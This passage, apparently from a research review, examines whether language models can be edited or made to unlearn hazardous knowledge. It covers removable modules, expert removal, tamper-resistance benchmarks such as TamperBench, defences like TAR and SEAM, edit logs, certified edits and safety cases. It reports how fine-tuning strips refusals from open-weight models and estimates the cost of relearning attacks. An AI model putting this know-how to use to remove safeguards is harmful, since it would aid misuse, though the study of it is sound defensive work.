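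Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. The removable part of each layer was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. They compared this model with models trained on filtered data. The weak filter left out biology articles, and the strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table shows how much biology text each model had to be fine-tuned on to predict biology text as well as a model trained on everything.

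| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after ordinary training | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

RMU did badly, as in earlier relearning tests. The more important comparison is with filtering, where masking only equalled the strict filter. But the masked model was better at the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and earth science than the strictly filtered model, which had been trained on nothing about them. It was also worse at biology than either filtered model. Medical articles contain a good deal of biology, and masking apparently let the model learn the medicine from them while putting more of the biology in the removable part. The same training run also gives the developer a complete model that includes biology.

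The masked model learned more slowly, needing about 5% or 6% more computing power (the paper gives both figures) to match an ordinary model on general knowledge. It also did worse on general knowledge than both filtered models, which had trained on other text in place of the biology. This weakens the relearning result, because a generally worse model has more to learn. To check this, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge as the masked model. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the masked model relearned biology about as fast as the weakly filtered one.

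### Several removable parts

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended routing to several subjects at once, because users such as a hospital and a security firm need different capabilities. In its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), each layer keeps its normal MLP block, the core, and gains one small extra MLP for each restricted subject. Labelled text on a subject always updates that subject's module, and updates the core with a probability the developer chooses. On ordinary text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without one.

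Roland and colleagues score a model by its compute ratio. A ratio of 0.8 on some kind of text means the model predicts that text as well as an ordinary model did after 80% of its training. The target is 1 for what the model should keep and the filtered model's score for what it should lose. The filtered model scores above zero because general language skills help with any text. These are the ratios for a small model trained on children's stories, in which topics such as alien encounters stood in for restricted subjects. MaxEnt is a method of unlearning after training.

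| Method | Ordinary stories | Topic kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM matched filtering on every measure and needed one training run instead of five. The same held for an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The modules can be turned on in any combination, so four modules give 16 versions of the model.

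When Roland and colleagues raised the chance of updating the core from 0 to 1 in the small model, the ratio for ordinary stories improved from 0.90 to 0.97. But the ratio for removed topics after relearning rose from 0.78 to 0.97, which means the topics were hardly removed at all. Their main experiments used chances of 0.3 and 0.5.

When all the training text was labeled, training a model on filtered data and then adding a separate LoRA module for each restricted subject worked about as well as GRAM on the realistic subjects. GRAM had an advantage when half of the training text had no label. Its ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the LoRA method, though its ratio for ordinary text was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99). Since no developer has perfect labels, this is probably the best argument for GRAM.

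Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and both methods removed knowledge more thoroughly in larger models. But the researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and their relearning attack used about 0.5 million tokens for each subject, roughly 600 times less text than the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. They also don't know whether the separation survives post-training, which every commercial model goes through.

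### A removable part for every article

All of this assumes a short list of subjects. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) instead made each of Wikipedia's roughly six million articles removable, so the developer doesn't have to guess which ones will need to be removed. Six million modules would be far too many, so each layer of their model has a pool of 8,000 neurons, and each article's title determines a random set of 100 of them. While the model reads an article, it uses that article's 100 neurons and another 500 that all articles share.

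Training determines which of the two groups of neurons stores each fact. Every article changes the shared neurons, so a fact that appears only once is soon overwritten there. The article's own neurons receive less interference, so they retain the fact. A fact that appears in many articles is reinforced enough to stay in the shared neurons.

In a model with a billion parameters, switching off the neurons assigned to an article removed the facts found only in that article and kept the facts that also appeared in others. Retraining without the article had much the same effect. Two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate. A second model was trained with the Harry Potter books as a single source. With the neurons for the books switched off, it relearned the books no faster than a model that had never seen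 them. When NPO was used instead, ten steps of fine-tuning reversed the unlearning.

Switching neurons off leaves their weights in the file, though, and anyone with the file could switch them on again. For an open-weight model, the developer would have to delete them, and any two articles share an average of 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 neurons. That is harmless for one deletion. But after deleting 80 articles, the share of the pool that remains is

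(1 − 100/8,000)⁸⁰ ≈ 37%

so every other article would have lost nearly two-thirds of its own neurons.

The design also suits copyright and privacy better than safety. If fifty papers describe a dangerous laboratory method, the model would store it in the shared neurons, and deleting any one paper would not remove it. To remove it, the developer would have had to group those papers as a single source before training. Ghosal and colleagues call handling requests that don't match a predefined source an open problem.

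### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Most developers have already trained a model in the ordinary way. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method for mixture-of-experts models that is meant to gather hazardous knowledge into new experts after pre-training.

REX first adds eight experts to every layer. They start as copies of the experts that the router picks more often for hazardous text than for ordinary text, and REX scales down the originals to weaken the knowledge stored in them. It then trains the model much as selective gradient masking does. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, while ordinary text runs without the new experts and updates only the old ones. Both kinds of text also train the router, with extra penalties that steer hazardous text towards the new experts and ordinary text away from them. Finally,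 the developer removes the new experts and uses RMU to clean up what remains.

After removal, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 32.4% on WMDP's biology questions. Fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions raised its score to 42.8%. With RMU alone, the best of nine unlearning methods before fine-tuning, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

However, Jin and colleagues reattached the removable experts before that fine-tuning and cut them out again afterwards. The router kept sending biology to these experts, so removing them also removed much of what the model had relearned. The RMU model had no removable part to hold what it relearned. Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned the model without reattaching the experts, as anyone who downloaded it would have to. The table gives WMDP biology scores in per cent for all three models they tested.

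| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts cut out, no cleanup | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| New experts cut out, then cleanup | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Fine-tuned with the experts attached, then cut out | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| Fine-tuned after the experts were cut out | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |

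For a released Qwen3.5, the relevant figure is therefore 63.0%. The 42.8% figure is a fair guide to how well REX holds up through a developer's own post-training before release. At 63.0%, REX is still 15 points better than RMU, but for Gemma 4 it is only 5 points better. The fine-tuning data also contained no life-science material, so these scores show how much knowledge comes back by accident. A deliberate relearning attack would presumably recover more.

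The second row also qualifies the claim that REX relocates the knowledge. Removing the new experts lowered Qwen3.5's score only about a third of the way from its original level to chance, and the cleanup lowered it most of the remaining way. For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the score after fine-tuning without the experts is almost the same as before cleanup. Fine-tuning may have undone the RMU cleanup, as it does elsewhere, leaving only the effect of removing the experts. Gemma 4, however, kept a good part of the cleanup's benefit.

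### What the developer has to know in advance

These methods differ in how much a developer must foresee. Editable Training requires the least, only the kind of edit (a new label for a picture, say), but Sinitsin and colleagues showed that it makes corrections less damaging, not that it can remove a capability. For filtering, selective gradient masking and GRAM, the developer must choose the subject before pre-training starts. Absorption lets the developer label only some of the relevant text, but the developer still has to choose the subject. REX postpones that choice until after pre-training, but it needs another round of training and the removal is less complete.

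To set aside a removable module, developers need to know before training what they may want to remove. This is easy for some hazards. For example, they already know that they may not want a model to help with biological weapons. But nobody knew about the goblin habit or GPT-4o's flattery until the models were in use, so no one would have set aside a module for either.

Routing can separate behaviours as well as knowledge, at least in a toy setting. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to walk to either a diamond or a ghost on a small grid, and sent what it learned about each to a different expert. Even when they could check only a small share of cases to see which one the agent had reached, keeping just the diamond expert produced an agent that mostly walked to diamonds. But before training began, they had to know that ghosts were the problem and be able to recognise one.

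The developer also has to decide early which knowledge belongs to a subject. Knowledge for making vaccines overlaps with knowledge for making weapons, and Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to separate capabilities that overlap so much. If a virology module turns out to contain something every doctor needs, or if the core learned something dangerous from general biology that should have been in the module, the developer can switch the module on or off but can't change what it covers without training the model again.

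## Does being easy to edit also make a model easy to tamper with?

A developer wants its own edits to a model to work and other people's to fail, but an editing method works the same way whoever uses it. In the theorem from Sutton and colleagues, for example, the high intrinsic dimension that keeps a repair from triggering on the wrong inputs also helps hide an attacker's edit from testers.

Editing can be easier than tampering only if outsiders lack something the developer has, or want different changes. An outsider may not have the weights, the training data or an earlier copy of the model. Outsiders may also want changes that no responsible developer would make, such as making the model help with biological weapons. But the two sets of changes overlap. If a model refuses to explain how to store bleach safely, its developer will want to weaken that refusal, and most attackers also want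 to weaken refusals. Corrections are also easy to reverse. In Caddeo and colleagues' tests, a second edit restored the model's preference for the original answer in at least 98.9% of cases.

### Three ways to offer a model

The developer's advantage over outsiders depends mostly on who holds the weights.

| | Closed weights | Closed weights with a fine-tuning service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
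| Who can change the weights | The developer | The developer, and customers through the provider's system | Anyone with a copy |
| How the provider can stop harmful changes | By keeping the weights secure | By screening training data, monitoring use and closing accounts | It can't, after release |
| Whom a correction reaches | Every user | Every user, though customised versions may need separate work | Only users who install it |

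Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could withdraw the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, but could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released that year. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month. Stopping downloads can still slow a faulty model's spread, as the UK AI Security Institute notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, and a better replacement may make people abandon the faulty model sooner.

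A fine-tuning service gives customers some of the freedom of open weights while the provider keeps the files. Thinking Machines describes its own service, Tinker, this way in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Customers can choose their data and training methods, and the provider can monitor them, keep its guardrails in place and cut off access. Thinking Machines accepts that this allows more misuse than ordinary access does. Casper and colleagues list reliably detecting disguised harmful training data as an unsolved problem.

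People do remove safeguards from open-weight models. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models on the platform in July 2026 with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. These models may not be far behind the best closed ones. The International AI Safety Report (2025) put the gap between leading open and closed models at less than a year.

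Once a model's weights are public, easy editing helps anyone with a copy, including a hospital that wants to fix an outdated drug dose and an attacker who wants to remove the model's refusals.

### TamperBench

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how well refusals survive tampering. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Eight kinds fine-tuned the model, two on harmless data and six on harmful data, and the ninth altered its hidden states as it ran.

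To measure harm, they used StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how far they comply and how specific and convincing they are. A badly damaged model might comply with everything and still be useless to an attacker. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted only tampering that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

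severity = highest StrongREJECT score over all settings tried, provided MMLU-Pro after ≥ 0.9 × MMLU-Pro before

Each combination of model and tampering method was tested with 40 settings. This matters because a defence can look strong when the attack's settings are badly chosen.

After tampering, every model had a worst-case harm score above 0.74, and undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Mistral-7B-Instruct had already scored 0.64 before tampering, so tampering did not cause all of that harm. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, but this result too comes from the most harmful of the 40 settings, so it overstates the damage a typical developer would do by accident.

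In a smaller test, larger models were no more resistant to tampering. After one form of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. Larger models may score higher partly because they write better answers, which also raises the score. Post-training slightly lowered the scores of Qwen3 models after tampering but slightly raised those of Llama 3 models.

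The defences mostly failed. TAR, one of the methods in Che and colleagues' comparison, lowered the worst-case score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score fell from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any tampering. About 0.08 of that drop came from misformatted answers and the rest from wrong ones. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. Four left the average score after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, no better than guessing among ten options. The tampered models still complied with harmful requests.

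Some defences did work against a much weaker attack, with less training and only 2% harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, it cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but Llama-3-8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Neither Booster nor a version of TAR withstood the full attack. Casper and colleagues found a similar gap in the wider literature. Papers on defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but in other teams' tests even the best defences resisted only several hundred training steps.

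TamperBench doesn't show whether more editable models are easier to tamper with. It did not test ordinary edits, and the undefended 7B and 8B models had similar worst-case scores, which left little difference for editability to explain. It also covered only refusals, and a model that never learned a dangerous subject might resist tampering much better than one that learned to refuse questions about it.

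### Keeping control of the weights

Ordinary security is still the simplest way to ensure that only the developer can edit a model easily, and it can apply within a company too. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* suggests that researchers could do much of their work through a service like Tinker, so fewer would need direct access to sensitive weights.

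Developers can also delay publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI helped to write, describes how the company first gave vetted security partners controlled access to its model GLM-5.3. Z.AI then widened access and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until it published them, it could still correct the model for everyone.

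Before release, a developer can tamper with its own model to see what an attacker would gain. Thinking Machines fine-tuned its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and found that they offered no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and it still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. Both companies argued that tampering would add little to the existing risk, but neither made its model hard to tamper with. That argument will be harder to make for a model at the frontier.

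Other proposals would let people run a model without letting them change it freely. A developer could tie the weights to secure hardware, keep some layers on its own servers, or encrypt the model so that it runs only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Casper and colleagues report that current encrypted systems can handle only tens of millions of parameters in practice, and that attackers may be able to reconstruct withheld layers. Hardware locks need specialised equipment that many users don't have.

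### Signed and logged edits

*Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and other studies show that people can use editing methods to insert misinformation or weaken safeguards. Ordinary edits may also weaken safeguards by accident. Li and colleagues, who also edited the Pythia models, found that a few dozen edits with most editing methods worsened Llama-2-7B's scores on tests of truthfulness and toxic language. Many of the scores improved again after 100 edits, which they attribute to general damage to the model, so these tests are a poor guide to the safety of a heavily edited model.

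*Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (2025) argues that users currently have no reliable information about how a model has changed, and calls for trusted records of updates. A developer could provide these records by publishing a log of edits and cryptographically signing each version. Users could then check that a file came from the developer and that nobody has altered it since. These measures would protect users who want the genuine model, but they would not stop anyone from deliberately using a tampered one.

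A signature also doesn't prove that the log is true. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) shows that the weight changes made by locate-then-edit methods reveal a good deal about what was edited. An auditor could partly check the log by comparing this with the developer's stated purpose, and the paper recommends making "edit auditability" a standard requirement. But if the edit was meant to remove somebody's private information, anyone who has both versions of the model might be able to recover it. The paper proposes camouflaging updates to prevent this, which would presumably make auditing harder too.

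A developer could in principle prove that it trained a model in a particular way without revealing the training data. Casper and colleagues say that proving this for large training runs still takes far too much computation, and that many safety procedures are hard to express in a form a proof can cover.

### Deleting knowledge before release

A removable module can make the same change easy for the developer and hard for everyone else. Suppose a developer confines a model's knowledge of virology to one module and deletes that module from the public version. The developer can restore the knowledge by reattaching its private copy, while an outsider has to train the model on virology again.

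Roland and colleagues suggest using their modules in this way for open releases, but they expect an attacker with much more data or computing power than their relearning test used to recover some of the capability. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have shown such separation only at small scale. REX, which moves knowledge after pre-training, gave less protection once outsiders fine-tuned the models without the removed experts.

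Resistance that sounds impressive in tokens may not cost much to overcome. The attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about nine hours. This fits Casper and colleagues' estimate that attacks of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Getting suitable training data may be harder, but they say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

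Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether filtering made the *Deep Ignorance* models resistant to tampering. Models with different weights can give identical outputs but learn at different speeds, as in Bakman and colleagues' example of a network with two weights. Rosati and colleagues changed the weights of the filtered and unfiltered models without changing their outputs, then fine-tuned them briefly on WMDP's biology questions. The table shows average accuracy over three runs, in per cent.

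| Model | Questions used in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered, slower form | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| Filtered, original form | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, faster form | 69.3 | 54.0 |

The form of the weights clearly affected how fast the models learned, and anyone with the weights can easily change their form. But these results don't fully support the suggestion that filtering may provide little or no resistance. The faster filtered model still scored six points below the original unfiltered one on questions outside its training set, although scores varied by several points between runs. The unfiltered model might also have learned faster in another form. And these attacks lasted 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*.

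The paper's theoretical result is more certain. It describes a simple model that contains no information about the forbidden answers, by a measure like Deeb and Roger's, yet relearns them in one step. Removing the information therefore doesn't guarantee that relearning will be slow.

Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering can give lasting protection for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. TamperBench tested refusals, so a developer can't count on filtering to solve the problem TamperBench exposed.

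### Resisting only chosen changes

Ideally, users could change a released model in any way except harmful ones. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines two defences with this aim. TAR simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, measures how harmful the model becomes, and adjusts the original weights to reduce that harm. TAR is almost the reverse of Sinitsin and colleagues' Editable Training, which simulates edits during training so that later edits work well.

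The other defence, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let L_harm be the loss an attacker wants to lower and L_ordinary the loss on ordinary tasks. A small training step of size η along the attacker's gradient changes the ordinary loss by about

−η ⟨∇L_harm, ∇L_ordinary⟩

SEAM trains a model so that the gradients of its harmful-training loss and its ordinary loss point in opposite directions. Each step towards harmful behaviour then raises the ordinary loss. But this holds only for small steps near the released weights, and an attacker can train in other ways. According to the paper, simple attacks could defeat both defences.

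Update-matched unlearning slowed relearning in a small model without making the model harder to train on something else, which suggests that selective resistance is possible for knowledge. It is harder to see how this could work when a legitimate change resembles a harmful one, as with removing the refusal to discuss bleach.

Developers can avoid much of this conflict by keeping an undefended copy of the model. They can edit that copy, apply the defence again and release the result, so a correction requires one more round of defensive training. Honest users of an open model have only the resistant copy, and any defence that stops an attacker from weakening its refusals may also stop these users from correcting a mistaken refusal.

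## Should editability count in a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can inform the decision whether to release a powerful model. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the idea to AI from the six British industries that already use it.

The main claim in a safety case is about a particular system in a particular setting, for example that a model offered through the developer's own service has less than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next year. The developer breaks this into narrower claims, such as that nobody will use the model to make a biological weapon, or that nobody will copy its weights from the servers. Each narrower claim needs evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports it. For the weapon claim, the evidence might be that the model fails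 a set of related tasks even after fine-tuning on human demonstrations. The argument would be that anyone using the model to make a weapon would need it to do such tasks, and that fine-tuning would have brought out any hidden ability to do them. If either part of that argument is wrong, the model's failure on the tasks is only weak evidence for the claim.

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments into four groups. A developer can argue that the model couldn't cause the harm even without restrictions (inability), that safeguards around the model would stop it (control), or that it would behave well despite being capable of harm (trustworthiness). For very advanced systems, the developer might eventually rely on the word of a credible AI adviser (deference). The argument has to hold for the whole period the case covers. An edit during that period changes the model, so it can undermine the case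 as well as repair it.

### Unlearning as an argument

Clymer and colleagues count unlearning as a form of control. In their version, the developer erases dangerous facts from the model, keeps checking whether it has relearned them, and erases them again if it has. They rate the method as moderately practical and say it scales well, since even a very capable system couldn't carry out some cyberattacks without knowing certain facts about the target. They rate its strength "moderate" in one place and "weak - moderate" in another. On their scale, a moderate argument can make a system safe enough only in combination with others, and a weak one provides only supplementary evidence.

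Their main reservation is that many routes to harm don't depend on specific facts. For instance, a model could persuade a staff member to help it, and removing its ability to persuade people might also damage its general reasoning.

That rating dates from March 2024, and relearning tests since then make the argument look weaker. Control arguments depend on the weights being secure, so unlearning can still support the safety case for a hosted model but can add very little to the case for an open-weight one.

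### Two claims about editing

A safety case could use editing to support the claim that a particular edit removed a particular hazard, or the claim that if faults are found later, the developer can correct them within a stated time.

Evidence that a hazard has been removed from a model does little to show that its developer can fix later faults quickly, and the reverse is also true. A developer that trained a model with a removable virology module, and deleted the module before release, might have good evidence that the hazard is gone but no quick way to fix a habit of flattering users. OpenAI showed that it could correct a fault quickly when it rolled back its flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day, but it hadn't removed anything from the model's weights. Unlike the claim about a hazard, which concerns one finished model, the claim about later faults also concerns the developer's staff,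 tools and procedures, so the evidence for it has to come from practice runs.

### Proving that an edit removed a skill

Developers usually check an edit by testing it. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, instead prove what an edit does for every input in a region. Their networks have a separate output for each of two skills, A and B, and a skill is present on an input if its output there is above zero. Let g be the network after the edit. The edit provably removes skill A over a region R if

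g_A(x) ≤ 0 for every x in R

where the original network's output for A was above zero throughout R. A certified edit also preserves skill B, which means that B's output stays above zero wherever B should respond and at or below zero wherever it shouldn't.

The region is continuous, so it contains infinitely many inputs. To cover them all, a program called a solver searches for an input that breaks the claim. If the solver proves that no such input exists, that proof is the certificate. Uddin and colleagues then widen the region in every direction until the claim fails. The certified radius is the largest margin at which the claim still holds.

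They also prove that no finite, deterministic black-box test can establish removal. (A black-box test looks only at the model's outputs, and a deterministic one involves no random choices.) The proof is a recipe for building a network that fools the test. Any finite set of test inputs leaves gaps. Choose a gap in the first input coordinate x₀, with its centre at c and a half-width of w, and add three neurons to skill A's output:

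tent(x₀) = β [ σ(x₀ − c + w) − 2σ(x₀ − c) + σ(x₀ − c − w) ]

Here σ(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and β sets the height. The sum is zero outside the gap and rises to βw at its centre. If the rest of skill A's output is −βw/2, the total is negative at every test input but positive in a narrow band around c, where the skill remains.

Letting the tester choose each input based on earlier outputs doesn't help. Suppose a properly edited network passes a deterministic test. Adding a tent function that is zero at every input the test tried leaves those outputs unchanged, so the test will use the same inputs and the altered network will pass too.

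Uddin and colleagues built a two-input network of this kind. It passed tests at 40,401 grid points and 300 random points, but the solver found an input on which skill A still worked. Such inputs formed a band 0.0006 wide, between grid points 0.002 apart.

Such flaws can also arise without anyone planting them. Among 160 ordinarily trained networks with four or five inputs, three had an edit that passed a full grid, 1,000 random inputs and the checks on skill B, but failed the proof. The researchers found no such edit in another 160 networks with two or three inputs.

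The theorem is less surprising than it may sound, because spot checks of any software can't prove a claim about every point of a continuous region. Prompts are also made of separate tokens, so there are only finitely many of a given length. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ prompts of 50 tokens, which is too many to test.

### What random tests and access to the weights add

Random testing can't prove that a skill is gone either, but it can limit how common the surviving inputs are. If a share v of the region survives, the chance that m random inputs all miss it is

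(1 − v)^m

In the two-input network, the grid spacing implies that the region was 0.4 wide, so v was 0.0006 / 0.4, or 0.15%. The 300 random inputs therefore had a 64% chance of missing the band, while 2,000 would have had a 95% chance of finding it. The natural flaws were much smaller. Two million random inputs hit none of the surviving regions, so their share is below about 1.5 in a million with 95% confidence.

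A limit like that is more informative about accidents than about misuse. If a service answers a billion prompts a day, a fault that appears in one answer in a million will appear 1,000 times a day. But an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random, and anyone who finds one that works can use it repeatedly and share it.

Testers with access to the weights can also use them to search for inputs that still elicit the removed knowledge, fine-tune a copy to see whether that knowledge returns, or attempt a proof. The impossibility result does not cover these methods.

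The proofs can also measure side effects. In a toy network whose two skills used separate neurons, deleting skill A's neurons left skill B's certified radius unchanged at 0.0996. Removing A with an ordinary steering vector reduced B's radius, and at one of the stronger settings it fell to 0.0656. In a small transformer, no steering strength both removed A and preserved B.

Even a proof of removal doesn't show that the model has lost the underlying information. In another toy network, where the skills shared neurons, the solver proved that skill A was gone, but changing the input A depended on could still move its output by up to 10, compared with 63 before the edit. A certificate also applies only to the current weights, and a single further update can undo a safeguard that passed every earlier test.

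The larger obstacle is scale. The solver could handle a simplified transformer with hidden states of eight numbers and prompts of six tokens, but ran out of time on one twice as wide with eight-token prompts. For a standard two-layer transformer, Uddin and colleagues instead calculated conservative bounds on the output. They proved removal up to a radius of 0.0091, while the best attack succeeded at 0.03. Swapping one token for another moves the input at least 324 times as far as the certified radius, so the proof covers small numerical changes to a prompt but not changes in wording.

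The proofs also need an exact definition of the skill. One of the test skills was recognising whether a text has more opening than closing quotation marks, which a short program can check. No program can decide in general whether an answer helps someone make a weapon, so Uddin and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. Clymer and colleagues had already rated formal proof as potentially very strong evidence but impractical, and knew of no formal property sufficient to show that a model is trustworthy. For now, a developer who claims to have removed a hazard from a large model has to rely on tests.

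### A sample claim about repair time

A claim about future corrections is useful only if someone could show it to be false. The example below is for a hosted model, and its thresholds are illustrative.

| Part of the claim | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | The claim covers this model for 12 months and two kinds of fault: false statements of fact, and answers to requests that the published policy says the model should refuse. |
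| Repair | Within 72 hours of confirming a fault, the developer releases a corrected model. The fault appears in at most 1% of its answers to 1,000 new test prompts, including rewordings and attempts to bring the fault back. |
| Side effects | Scores on a fixed set of ability tests fall by no more than half a point, and the model passes every safety test that it passed before. |
| Durability | The repair still meets the 1% limit after the next routine update. |
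| Success rate | At least 99% of repairs meet all of these conditions, with 95% confidence. |
| Fallback | Within 4 hours of confirming a fault, the developer blocks the affected requests. If no repair passes within 72 hours, it returns to an earlier version without the fault or withdraws the model. |

The 72 hours start when the developer confirms the fault, because a developer can't commit to repairing a fault it hasn't noticed. A complete safety case would need a separate claim about how quickly monitoring finds faults. The time limit includes testing the corrected model, which could easily take longer than the edit.

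A repair counts as a success only if it meets every condition, and current editors would probably fall well short of 99%. In the test with 100,000 facts, generality was only 57.6%, so many edits would have failed on the reworded prompts alone.

### What 300 trial edits can show

To support the claimed success rate, the developer could draw 300 faults at random from the kinds in scope, repair each one and count the failures. Suppose that all 300 repairs succeed. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is

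(1 − p)³⁰⁰

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

300 successes in 300 trials are enough to claim a failure rate below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n trials without a failure is 3/n, which also gives the limit for the two million random inputs. A single failure in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and the developer would need roughly 473 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

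The result applies only to faults of the kind sampled. If all 300 faults were outdated facts about politicians, the trials would provide no evidence about correcting flattery. The trials also have to be independent, and 300 edits about ten subjects may provide little more evidence than ten edits would. And if the developer made each trial edit on a fresh copy of the model, the result wouldn't apply to the 50th edit to the same copy.

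If every trial took the full 72 hours and one team ran them in turn, 300 trials would take almost two and a half years. A developer would probably automate the editing and testing for the 300 trials, then run a few full drills that included the staff who confirm faults and approve releases. But ten successful drills would show only that the full process fails less than about 26% of the time, so the evidence that the organisation can use the editor would be weaker than the evidence that the editor works.

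### What current rules and frameworks ask for

The most detailed official guidance is probably the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary and helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

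Developers who sign the code agree to keep monitoring a model after release. If its risks become unacceptable, they must restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering training data, inputs and outputs, and fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests. The list doesn't include unlearning or weight editing, although it is open-ended and fine-tuning for refusals is similar to both.

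The code has deadlines for reporting serious incidents but none for correcting the fault. A developer has two days to report its model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health. In its first report, the developer must describe what it has done or intends to do in response, and it must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

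One rule could slow corrections down. A signatory must update its safety report if it has reason to think a change to the model undermines its earlier justification for releasing it. If the change is deliberate, the signatory must finish a full risk assessment before the changed model reaches the market, although it can reuse earlier work that still applies. Correcting a date is unlikely to trigger this rule, but substantially changing what the model will refuse might. The precaution is sensible given how often edits have side effects, but a 72-hour limit would have to allow time for the assessment, or the developer would have to rely on its fallback in the meantime.

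Developers' own policies mostly cover what to do before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises the safety frameworks of 12 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Most set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches one, the company adds security and safeguards, restricts access, holds back the release or stops development. Many also call for a safety case or an analysis of the risk that remains after safeguards. Unlike the rules for aviation or nuclear power, the frameworks typically have no explicit numerical limits on risk. System cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, usually cover the model's training, pre-release test results and known limitations.

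Neither the ten commitments in the European Commission's code nor the report's summaries of the 12 frameworks include a measure of editability. The summaries are short and date from 2025, so a full framework or a system card may contain one, but there is no sign that measuring editability is normal practice.

### Would it make models safer?

The benefit of a repair claim depends on how the harm happens. Clymer and colleagues are concerned with catastrophes, such as events that kill thousands of people, and a correction made 72 hours after such an event comes too late. Editability matters more for harms that build up over time and for dangerous faults that testers or users report before anyone exploits them.

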